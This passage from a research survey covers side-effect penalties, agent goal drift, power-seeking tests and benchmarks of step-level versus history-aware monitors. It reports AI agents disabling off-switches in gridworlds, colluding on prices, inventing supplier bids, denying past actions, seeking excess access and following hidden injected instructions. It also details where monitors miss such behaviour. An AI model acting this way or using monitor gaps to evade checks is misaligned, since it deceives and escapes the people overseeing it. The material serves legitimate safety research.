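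Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i the agent could get by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) values, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from the real reward. The auxiliary rewards stand in for whatever the designers might later want. Even random ones work to some extent, and five random ones were enough to make the agent cautious in these gridworlds.

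AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain this with a gridworld in which the run ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch keeps open all the options that a shutdown would close, so a penalty on losses alone is zero. Agents given only that penalty did disable the switch. An AUP agent that simulated future steps left the switch alone, even though this meant missing the goal.

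*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP preserves only the agent's own options. AUP would not penalize an agent for deleting a company's last backup if none of the auxiliary rewards depended on it. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe how an agent penalized for increasing its own power can build a second agent and let that one become powerful, because the penalty doesn't count the second agent's abilities.

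### A consequence of 100 and a penalty of 1

The simplest version of AUP compares an action with doing nothing for one step, and it fails the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues explain why with an example in which the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is switched on. If γ again discounts later rewards, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. After a shutdown the agent receives no more reward, so disabling the switch makes a difference of about 100.

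The formula, however, compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing now, and an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step. Turner and colleagues put the value of doing nothing at γ/(1 − γ), or 99. The penalty is therefore

100 − 99 = 1.

These figures treat the wait as costing one step's reward. If waiting were free, the penalty would be zero.

The same thing happens whenever an agent could take an action just as well one step later. Skipping the action once changes very little, so a one-step comparison makes it look harmless. A larger λ doesn't solve this. The agent that used only the one-step comparison didn't leave the switch alone until λ was above 1, and then it also stopped finishing its ordinary tasks, because reaching the goal earned it 1 − λ.

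### Simulating what follows if the agent stops

The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing further. The method runs one rollout in which the agent first takes the action and another in which it does nothing from the start. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running in the first rollout and shut down in the second, so the penalty reflects nearly the full 100.

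A rollout predicts a limited number of future steps, and its length matters in the same way as the length of a window over past actions. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which was step 9 in their experiments, where runs lasted at most 20 steps. They report that the length made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events, but those events were only a few steps away. A rollout that ends at step 9 would miss, for example, a vase that breaks at step 12.

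Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at all later times, weighting the comparison k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. The weights for a permanent effect that begins k steps ahead add up to γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, an effect that begins after two steps counts at 98% of its size, one that begins after 200 steps at 13%, and one after 500 steps at less than 1%. So even a rollout with no fixed end has a limited range in practice.

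The assumption that the agent stops can also mislead. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent takes off but can't prepare its landing, so the jump looks more dangerous than it is. Similarly, an agent that takes a website offline for a two-minute update would be penalized as if the site stayed offline. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next, for example by following its current policy.

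Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

### When an agent should undo its own effects

Even with accurate rollouts, the stepwise baseline can give an agent no incentive to prevent a side effect it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome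 is a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

So the agent has no reason to close the door. AUP could even penalize closing it, because saving the vase departs from the default. An agent that switches off some software tests to get through a difficult change would likewise have no reason from the penalty to switch them back on. The initial baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never acted.

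Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, and a clearly desirable one. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the purpose of the task. The agent should not put the vase back on the belt, because the task was to save it, but it should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop. They recommend using the initial baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent earns reward at every step in which the vase is intact, instead of once for moving it, it has a reason to leave the vase off the belt.

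Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no single finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal model of the task instead. The agent would have to leave in place whatever reaching its goal causes, but could undo its other effects. This works only for tasks with a distinct goal state, and someone has to supply the causal model.

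Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a limited number of steps and the penalty compares the result with doing nothing over those steps. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse something it did long ago. They worry more about late reversals because other people may have made decisions that depend on the change. The penalty would still miss effects that appear after the planned steps.

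The disagreement is partly about how much a designer can specify. Krakovna and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a reward function to cover what the task is meant to achieve, while Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is possible except in simple tasks. The door example is still hard for defenders of stepwise penalties to answer, because better prediction doesn't help. The agent is penalized for the correct consequence, but at a step when it can't yet close the door.

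### Adding up small effects

Whether these penalties catch an accumulation of small effects depends on the baseline and on whether the designer adds the penalties up or compares each one with a threshold. Suppose a room contains three vases, which the agent can break but not repair. Ignoring the agent's own position, the room has eight possible states, one for each combination of broken and intact vases. The agent can reach all eight at first, four after it breaks one vase, two after the second and one after the third. Relative reachability without discounting then gives these penalties:

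| Baseline | First vase | Second vase | Third vase | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Initial | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 2.125 |

A check that blocks any step with a penalty above 0.6 lets the agent break all three vases under the stepwise baseline. Under the initial baseline, the same check blocks the second breakage, because that step's penalty includes the damage from the first. Capping the sum of the stepwise penalties at 0.6 also blocks the second breakage.

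In a world that changes only when the agent acts, the stepwise penalties always add up to at least the net loss over the run, so their sum reflects any gradual damage that the deviation measure registers. Adding up penalties under the initial baseline has a different drawback. The agent is penalized again for the first vase at every later step, even if it does nothing more, which creates the incentive to offset.

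But a summed penalty in training only subtracts from the agent's reward, like the one point per dollar in the budget example, and doesn't set a limit on side effects. Suppose β is 10 and each broken vase saves the agent time worth 3 points. Breaking one vase gains 3 points but adds a penalty of 5. Breaking all three gains 9 and adds a total penalty of 8.75, so an agent that maximizes the total will break them all. The added penalty falls with each vase because fewer states remain to lose. For the deleted backups, it should rise instead, because the last copy matters most. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which could correct this, but someone would have to provide the weights.

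Naiff and Goel describe a penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that is based only on how much the agent's distance from the baseline has changed since the previous step. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from its baseline. An agent that repairs its damage recovers the points it lost. However, temporary damage adds nothing to the total penalty, even if it mattered while it lasted.

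### Few applications to language-model agents

Researchers have done little to apply these measures to language-model agents. The exact formulas require comparing all pairs of states or finding the best possible policy for every auxiliary goal, and neither is feasible for an agent that works on a company's computer systems. Scaling was hard even in simple games. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact version of the method from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues ran out of memory, though a neural-network version reduced the average number of side effects from three to about one. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested simple side-effect penalties in a richer simulated world and found that they almost always made the agent worse at its task.

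*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers studying language-model agents have mostly looked at the effects of tools during evaluation. In one such test, a language model imitates the tools, so that risky actions can be detected without doing damage.

The closest application of AUP is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace AUP's Q-values with scores from weaker models that act as overseers. The penalty for an action is the sum, over the overseers, of the difference between its score and the score of a cautious alternative. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. It then learns whether the action was a violation, and updates λ by

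λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the observed loss, α is the rate of violations the operator will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. Each violation therefore makes the system more cautious.

In one experiment, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. For the most thorough patch, the agent had a 50% chance of being secretly told to insert a vulnerability. Ten overseers saw each patch and a few random files from the project. When the system always chose the most thorough patch, it solved 29% of the problems, but 55% of the chosen patches contained a vulnerability. Always choosing the most minimal patch solved 12% and introduced no vulnerabilities. With a target of 5%, the system chose a vulnerable patch 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems.

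The system learned after every choice whether the patch was vulnerable, which made the target easier to match. Choosing the most thorough patch for a random one in eleven problems, and the minimal patch for the rest, would also give about 5% vulnerable patches and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. Using the overseers' scores therefore solved two or three more problems out of 300 than random selection would. The scores helped more in a text adventure game, where the system reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's reward.

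This method carries λ from one step to the next, but λ reflects only how often the method has been wrong, not the cumulative effect of the agent's actions. A 5% rate allows about 5 violations in 100 steps and about 500 in 10,000. The software problems were independent, so the experiment could not show whether the method catches damage that builds up. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

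Other recent work also uses reversibility but doesn't compare actions with doing nothing. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into classes by whether someone can reverse them. *POLAR* (2026) searches for tool calls that would undo what an agent has done. A call with an exact inverse gets full credit, one that the agent can only compensate for gets partial credit, and one that irreversibly uses something up gets none. For a sequence of calls, *POLAR* returns both a yes-or-no gate and a cumulative loss.

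*RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for breaking rules along the way, such as a rule to read data before changing it. On a benchmark that a small model rarely solved, the penalty cut the model's harmful actions about sixfold, with no statistically significant change in task success. The method requires each rule to be written in advance, whereas relative reachability and AUP were meant to protect things that nobody thought to list.

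## Simulations of goal drift and resource accumulation over long runs

The gridworld runs in which Turner and colleagues tested AUP were too short for much gradual change. Since 2025, researchers have run much longer simulations in which language-model agents manage investment funds and vending businesses, and have recorded whether the agents kept to their goals and what they acquired. Several of these simulations showed slow change, but slow change can still be obvious at every step. Finding out whether a step-level check would miss it requires running one on the transcripts, which few of these studies did.

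### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Their agent manages a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, gives it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It has tools to buy and sell stocks and look up emissions. In one quarter, the high-emission stocks had forecasts of 8% to 11% and the clean ones less than 2%, so no purchase could serve both profit and the climate.

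In one setting, the agent receives messages for 30 quarters that push it toward the other goal without ever telling it to change its goal. For example, a pension fund complains that low returns are hurting retirees, or a news article describes a rival that prospered after dropping its environmental rules. Once the agent starts to drift, it also receives articles praising its new direction.

In another setting, the agent must first pursue profit until the fund manages $5 billion, and then minimize emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers decide in advance when the fund reaches $5 billion, but the agent has to look up the figure and notice. The profit phase lasts 2 to 64 quarters, and the researchers score the agent on the next ten quarters. The longest transcripts exceed 140,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

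### Drift through action and through inaction

Arike and colleagues compare each run with a baseline run, in which the same agent has the goal but no pressure and no earlier holdings. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal. Drift through action is

max(0, φ_baseline − φ_run).

If the agent invests 80% of its budget according to the goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction applies only after a change of phase. If ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks bought for the temporary goal, the score is

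max(0, ψ_run − ψ_baseline).

Suppose the agent holds $100 million of high-emission stocks when the profit phase ends. It then receives $10 million a quarter, spends all of it on clean stocks and never sells anything. If prices stay flat, half the portfolio is still in high-emission stocks after ten quarters. Against a baseline with no such stocks, drift through action is zero and drift through inaction is 0.5.

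The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure alone produced action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with a profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with an emissions goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Adding a few sentences that told the agent this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loosely stated goal, since real fund managers do respond to their investors.

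The change of phase was harder for the models, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 quarters. Across models and conditions, inaction scores were higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks after the switch but kept more of the wrong ones after longer profit phases.

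To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were continuing the pattern of behavior in their history, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

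### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

If agents copy the pattern in their history, a reliable agent might go wrong by taking over from an unreliable one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in the same simulation. They scored the state of the portfolio in each quarter by

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B,

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and B is the total. The score is 0 if everything fits the goal and 1 if nothing does. An agent that corrects its portfolio can return to 0.

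The tests covered GPT-4o-mini and seven newer models or variants: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without extended reasoning. The models' goal was profit, and the pressure on them favored the environment.

| Test | Consistently at zero drift, or back to it |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters under pressure | All except GPT-4o-mini, apart from minor fluctuations |
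| 10 quarters after taking over from a drifted GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 |
| The same, with a history containing a 16-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| The same, with a history containing a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

After the first kind of takeover, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. After the temporary goal ended, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones. In an ordinary goal-switching run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B called two of its holdings prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", even though its instructions already required it to put all its funds into the best stocks.

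In the pressure test, every takeover began from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so each model's ten repetitions differed only in what happened afterwards. The effect was also much weaker in a second simulation, where an agent orders patients in an emergency room. The agent was instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest the effect was weaker because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. All the models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

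A monitor that looks for changes in behavior would miss inherited drift, because the agent that takes over continues the behavior already in its history. Comparing each trade with the written goal would avoid this problem.

### What one trade reveals

Both studies show that goal drift can develop over many steps, but neither ran a step-level judge on the trades, so they don't show whether step-level checks would miss it. Arike and colleagues used a model as a judge only to classify the goals that agents stated when asked at the end of a run.

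Some decisions in the transcripts do sound defensible. In one run with the profit goal, GPT-4o-mini noted which stock had the highest forecast, then bought another for diversification and cleaner technology. In a run by Arike and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to minimize emissions put half of its $21 million budget into clean stocks and tried to put the other half into two high-emission stocks, calling this a "balanced approach". The high-emission purchases failed only because those stocks were not on offer that quarter.

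In both runs, the system prompt told the agent to spend its whole budget on one goal and ignore the other. A reviewer who saw only the purchase order would have no reason to object, since fund managers often diversify. Given the prompt and the stock data as well, the reviewer could have rejected the trade, and seeing the earlier trades would have added little.

Earlier trades matter more when the goal is stated loosely. One low-growth purchase may be a sensible hedge for a fund that seeks profit, but 20 in a row suggest the agent has changed its goal. Drift through inaction leaves no bad trade to reject. In the example with $100 million of unsold stocks, every purchase is correct. However, the agent has to call a tool to end each quarter, and a supervisor could check the current portfolio at that call, since it reflects all earlier trades.

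### Gradual drift that step checks recorded

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift in agents with long-term memory as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with "no detectable anomaly at any single time step". Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, at least for much shorter runs. They gave an agent 12 programming requests in random order and a rule in its system prompt. Comments in the code argued against the rule, some with increasing urgency.

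In one version, the rule required the agent to rely on a stored login when handling payments, because checking the login again would be slow. The comments argued that skipping the check was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. The models drifted mostly toward values they seem to hold strongly, such as security, and they drifted little when the rule itself favored security.

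The researchers measured all this at the step level, by searching for a fixed pattern in the code that the agent wrote for each request. They also used a model as a judge, giving it the rule, the file before the edit and the agent's changes. The judge looked only for deliberate violations, and for GPT-5 mini it found the same rise from 0% to 100%. The drift was a gradual increase in how often violations occurred, and each violation was visible in its own step.

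This test favored step checks because the researchers chose rules that an agent either follows or breaks, with violations that a text search can find. An agent that lowers test coverage by half a percentage point at a time does not break a rule of this kind in any single edit.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports another kind of gradual divergence, in the competence of agents that use tools. The gap between failed and successful runs grew over the course of the run, whereas it would have been clear from the start if one early mistake usually ruined a run. Each departure from the standard sequence of tool calls slightly changed the information the agent had to work with, which made another departure more likely. A check on early steps would therefore detect little.

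### Scoring steps and scoring runs

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) did compare the two on the same transcripts. In these runs, an attacker steers an agent toward actions such as copying data out or deleting logs, using only legitimate tools. The paper scored single steps with nine measures, such as how uncertain a model was about the step's text, each computed with three models. The best combination reached an AUC of 73.5%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance.

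A model then scored the run on whether it stayed within the role the user had granted, pursued the user's goal and relied on evidence the agent actually had. With these scores, the AUC rose to between 97% and 99%.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the second method covers more steps and also includes a question about the user's task. Other results in the paper suggest that the question matters a great deal. He and colleagues tested existing safety judges on runs where the agent keeps working after it has finished, or only appears to have checked its evidence. The judges scored near zero whether they saw single steps, a three-step window or the full record. *SafetyDrift* likewise found little benefit from giving a judge a three-step window.

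The monitor that He and colleagues propose works while the agent is running. At each step, a model fills in a form about the step in light of the task and the history, and fixed formulas turn the answers into a deviation uₜ and a running total:

sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

With the two larger models tested, the monitor's F1 score for drift was above 93% on all three sets of tasks, and it raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of good runs. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. For runs that only looked finished or well supported, F1 ranged from 0% to 98%, with a median of 18%. The monitor did well where the software showed that a task was complete, and poorly where the agent only read documents.

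Their runs averaged 7.9 steps, which is too short to test slow accumulation, and the researchers constructed the drift themselves. If γ is below one, the total also decays, like the risk scores discussed earlier, so small deviations may never add up to enough to trigger an alarm.

### Businesses that reward accumulation

The longest simulations are of businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine and is scored on its final net worth. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, also from the testing company Andon Labs, in which a run covers a simulated year and many millions of tokens. Because agents in these tests are told to accumulate money, the final balance doesn't show whether they would take more than a task needs, though the way they earned the money may still be objectionable.

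In a simulated vending competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began coordinating prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a different test, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5 planning to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. The profit goal rewards this attempt to gain control over another business.

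Detecting these kinds of misconduct would require different information. A proposal to fix prices is visible in a single email, but identifying an invented bid requires looking up the real bids. Selling below an agreed price looks like ordinary competition unless the agreement is also visible. Futurism describes a case that spans an even longer period, in which Claude sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. Ignoring a complaint produces no action for a step-by-step check to review.

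*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) comes closest to testing a step-level check in this setting. The researchers classified each email separately, but they also compared its factual claims with the simulation's logs of what the agents had done. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6, under the name Charlie Downs, proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. Claims about cash were harder to check because balances change during the day, and comparing them with a single logged figure made too many honest statements look false.

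Judging a business run by an AI agent by its results can take a long time. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated company, and its mistakes appear only later, as customers leave and the company's reputation suffers.

### Taking more than the task needs

There is much less evidence on accumulation that a task does not call for. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models ten routine jobs in a row on a Linux computer, all in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per job. Every job could be done without extra access, but taking more would have offered some advantage. For example, an agent configuring remote logins could also add its own key so that it could always get back in.

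A judge model flagged 51 of 2,800 jobs as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases. The average rate for acquiring resources, which included hoarding and collecting unnecessary data, was 0.87%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate, 3.7%. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so it could at least recognize blatant cases.

Power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a sign of difficulty, so this is not evidence that agents accumulate more as time passes. Some of the flagged behavior was confusion, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the names of upcoming jobs and started on them without being asked. The judge always received the complete log, and the study did not compare it with a judge that saw one command at a time.

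*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) measured whether agents choose tools with more access than they need. In each of 544 scenarios, the agent had three tools with limited access and three with broader access, each of which could do the job. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open emails and files. The researchers made some calls to the limited tools fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as a lost connection.

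Six of the eleven models used a broader tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Models did this more often after a limited tool failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A check that has a list of the available tools can detect an immediate overreach from a single call. After a failure, it also needs a record of which limited tools the agent has already tried. *FORTIS* (2026) found a similar preference for excess access across model families, again with no attacker involved.

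Yang and colleagues' scenarios lasted at most five turns, so they measure single choices about access rather than how access accumulates. Azarm and colleagues call for tests lasting days or weeks, in which small gains in control could add up. None of these experiments gives an agent a fixed budget, checks each purchase, and records how often total spending exceeds the budget. They also don't track access that outlasts a job, such as standing permissions from users. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats such lasting authority as a separate risk from lasting memory, and finds much stronger public evidence for bounded episodes than for obligations that run over weeks or months.

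## Benchmarks comparing monitors that see one action with monitors that see more

Few of the simulations of long runs apply a step-level check to the transcripts. Monitoring benchmarks do, by giving several monitors the same recorded runs and varying how much of each run a monitor sees. A monitor here is a program, usually a language model, that scores an agent's work as it proceeds and flags it when a score reaches a threshold.

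### Harm spread over several requests

The most direct comparison is *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), from the University of Oxford. It tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of misuse. In the first, a user splits a harmful goal into several requests, usually about seven, that each look innocent alone, and the agent carries them out in turn. In the second, someone hides an instruction in an email or other tool result, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user.

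Most of the monitors are language models that give scores from 1 to 10, and Pramod and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor flags at most 10% of the harmless runs. One monitor receives only the agent's current message and rates the action in it. Another receives the whole conversation so far and rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together. With Google's open model Gemma 4 as the monitor, the single-message version flagged 78.4% of the harmful runs on split requests, and the whole-conversation version flagged 95.6%. AUC, where chance is 0.5, rose from 0.904 to 0.960. The researchers ran both versions on nine models, and the whole-conversation version had the higher AUC on all of them, by 0.033 to 0.089.

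History helps, but a monitor that saw only single messages still caught many of the harmful runs. This doesn't conflict with the proof that no single-step test can enforce a budget, because these runs are mostly unlike the budget example. The user's requests look harmless one at a time, but the monitor rates the agent's messages, and the agent usually does something openly harmful while carrying out the requests. Claude Opus 5, which labelled the runs, found such an action in all but 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs. Those 105 come closest to a run in which every step passes, and the researchers left them out when they computed recall. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence about harm that appears only when the steps are taken together.

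Adding unrelated harmless requests to the history had little effect on detection. In half of the transcripts with split requests, the researchers inserted these between the harmful requests, with a 50% chance of one in each gap. With Gemma 4, this changed AUC by at most 0.012 and lowered recall by one to five percentage points.

A 10% limit on false alarms is generous, since an operator with a thousand harmless runs a day would have to review up to a hundred of them. With a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of Gemma's three main monitors with the two kinds of misuse had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave the top score to so many harmless runs that any threshold low enough to flag anything would exceed the limit.

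### Whether the flag comes in time

These recall figures count a flag anywhere in the run. In one run of 72 messages, the agent first commits to a harmful action at message 25 and completes the user's overall goal at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that isn't yet harmful, and a flag at message 71 would come too late to prevent anything. Pramod and colleagues therefore also count only the runs whose first flag, at message t, satisfies

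E ≤ t ≤ X,

where E is the first harmful commitment and X is the action that achieves the overall goal. For split requests, the median length of this period is ten messages.

By this standard, the single-message monitor flagged 33.4% of the harmful runs in time, and the prefix monitor that judges overall intent flagged only 16.6%. Another prefix monitor, which receives the same conversation but rates only the agent's current action, flagged 43.3%. A two-stage monitor did best, at 49.5%. One model picks at least five quotations from the conversation so far, and another scores the agent using only the user's first message and those quotations.

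All four figures are best cases, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same runs that they used for the evaluation. They also report what happens when the threshold comes from a separate set of harmless runs, which is closer to what an operator could do:

| Monitor (Gemma 4, split requests) | First flag in time | Too early | Too late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
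| Prefix, judging overall intent | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Prefix, judging the current action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Quotations from the prefix | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

The prefix monitor that rates actions now falls behind the single-message monitor, and it also exceeds the limit on false alarms, flagging 13% of harmless runs. When another open model, Qwen3.6, is the monitor, the prefix version stays slightly ahead, at 39.5% against 36.4%. So the effect of history on timing depends on the model and the threshold, but its effect on recall barely changes with either.

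Nearly all the lost credit comes from flags that are too early. A monitor with the history can guess where the requests are heading once they begin to form a pattern, before the agent has done anything harmful. It is debatable whether these early flags are a fault. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation for the harm, which their labelling rules deliberately exclude from the period that counts. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and only one had no basis. An operator who wants to watch a suspicious run more closely might welcome a flag on preparation, but such a flag does more damage if it stops the agent automatically.

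The intent monitor's low score is partly an artefact too, because the monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's and often flags a request one message before the agent acts on it. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's messages, its best-case figure rose from 16.6% to 41.0%. The boundaries of the period are also uncertain. A second model labelled 40 of the runs independently, and its labels matched the original ones on the exact starting message in 67.5% of them.

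### What the monitor has to judge

On hidden instructions, the single-message monitor had an AUC of 0.921, while the prefix monitor that judges overall intent had 0.521, barely better than chance. The harmless runs also contain a hostile instruction, which the agent ignores. A monitor that rates the whole conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent follows it, and Gemma 4 gave the top score to 63% of the harmless runs. When the monitor was given the same prefix but asked about the agent's current action, the AUC was 0.985. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier also judges the action instead of the conversation.

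Refusals cause a similar problem. The researchers took 548 harmful runs, cut each at the first harmful step, and had the agent refuse that step, so nothing harmful happened. The single-message monitor still flagged 28% of these runs, the prefix monitor that rates actions flagged 47%, and the prefix monitor that judges intent flagged 95%. The intent monitor gave the refusal itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because the agent's stated reason for refusing confirmed that the user's purpose was bad. The other two monitors flagged earlier messages rather than the refusal. The monitors with more history raised more false alarms because suspicious requests remain in the record after the agent refuses.

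These results all come from synthetic data. A single Gemma 4 model wrote every agent message and invented every tool result after the starting material, usually with the harmful goal in its prompt, and it may have left clues that real runs would lack. To test whether including the goal created such clues, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 runs without it. After eight messages, the AUC of the prefix monitor that judges intent was 0.881, compared with 0.885 before regeneration, so including the goal seems not to have mattered. Other clues could remain, and using different models as monitors cannot rule them out because the transcripts stay the same.

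### How many earlier steps to include

Between the current step and the full prefix lies a window of recent steps. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested its length directly. Their 9,429 runs of coding agents average about 13 steps. Language models wrote the runs, partly from 127 patterns of misbehaviour, and each bad run has a label marking its first bad step, s. A detection counts as timely if the first flag comes at step d with

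s ≤ d ≤ s + 3.

Their main experiment compared methods on 216 held-out runs. A pattern matcher with 847 rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but only 23% of those detections were timely, about the same as flagging a random step (24%). On average, it flagged runs five steps before anything went wrong, and it also flagged 78% of the clean runs. GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each step together with the previous five, flagged 95% of the bad runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, and 89% of its detections were timely. Some of this advantage may come from seeing the earlier steps, but a language model also differs from a list of text patterns in many other ways.

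To isolate the effect of the window, the researchers kept the same language model and varied how many earlier steps the monitor saw, this time on 1,278 runs. The second-to-last column below multiplies recall by the timely share, which gives the share of all bad runs that the monitor caught in time.

| View | Recall | Timely share of detections | Caught in time | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
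| Current step only | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 510 ms |
| Three earlier steps | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 620 ms |
| Five earlier steps | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 710 ms |
| All earlier steps | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 850 ms |

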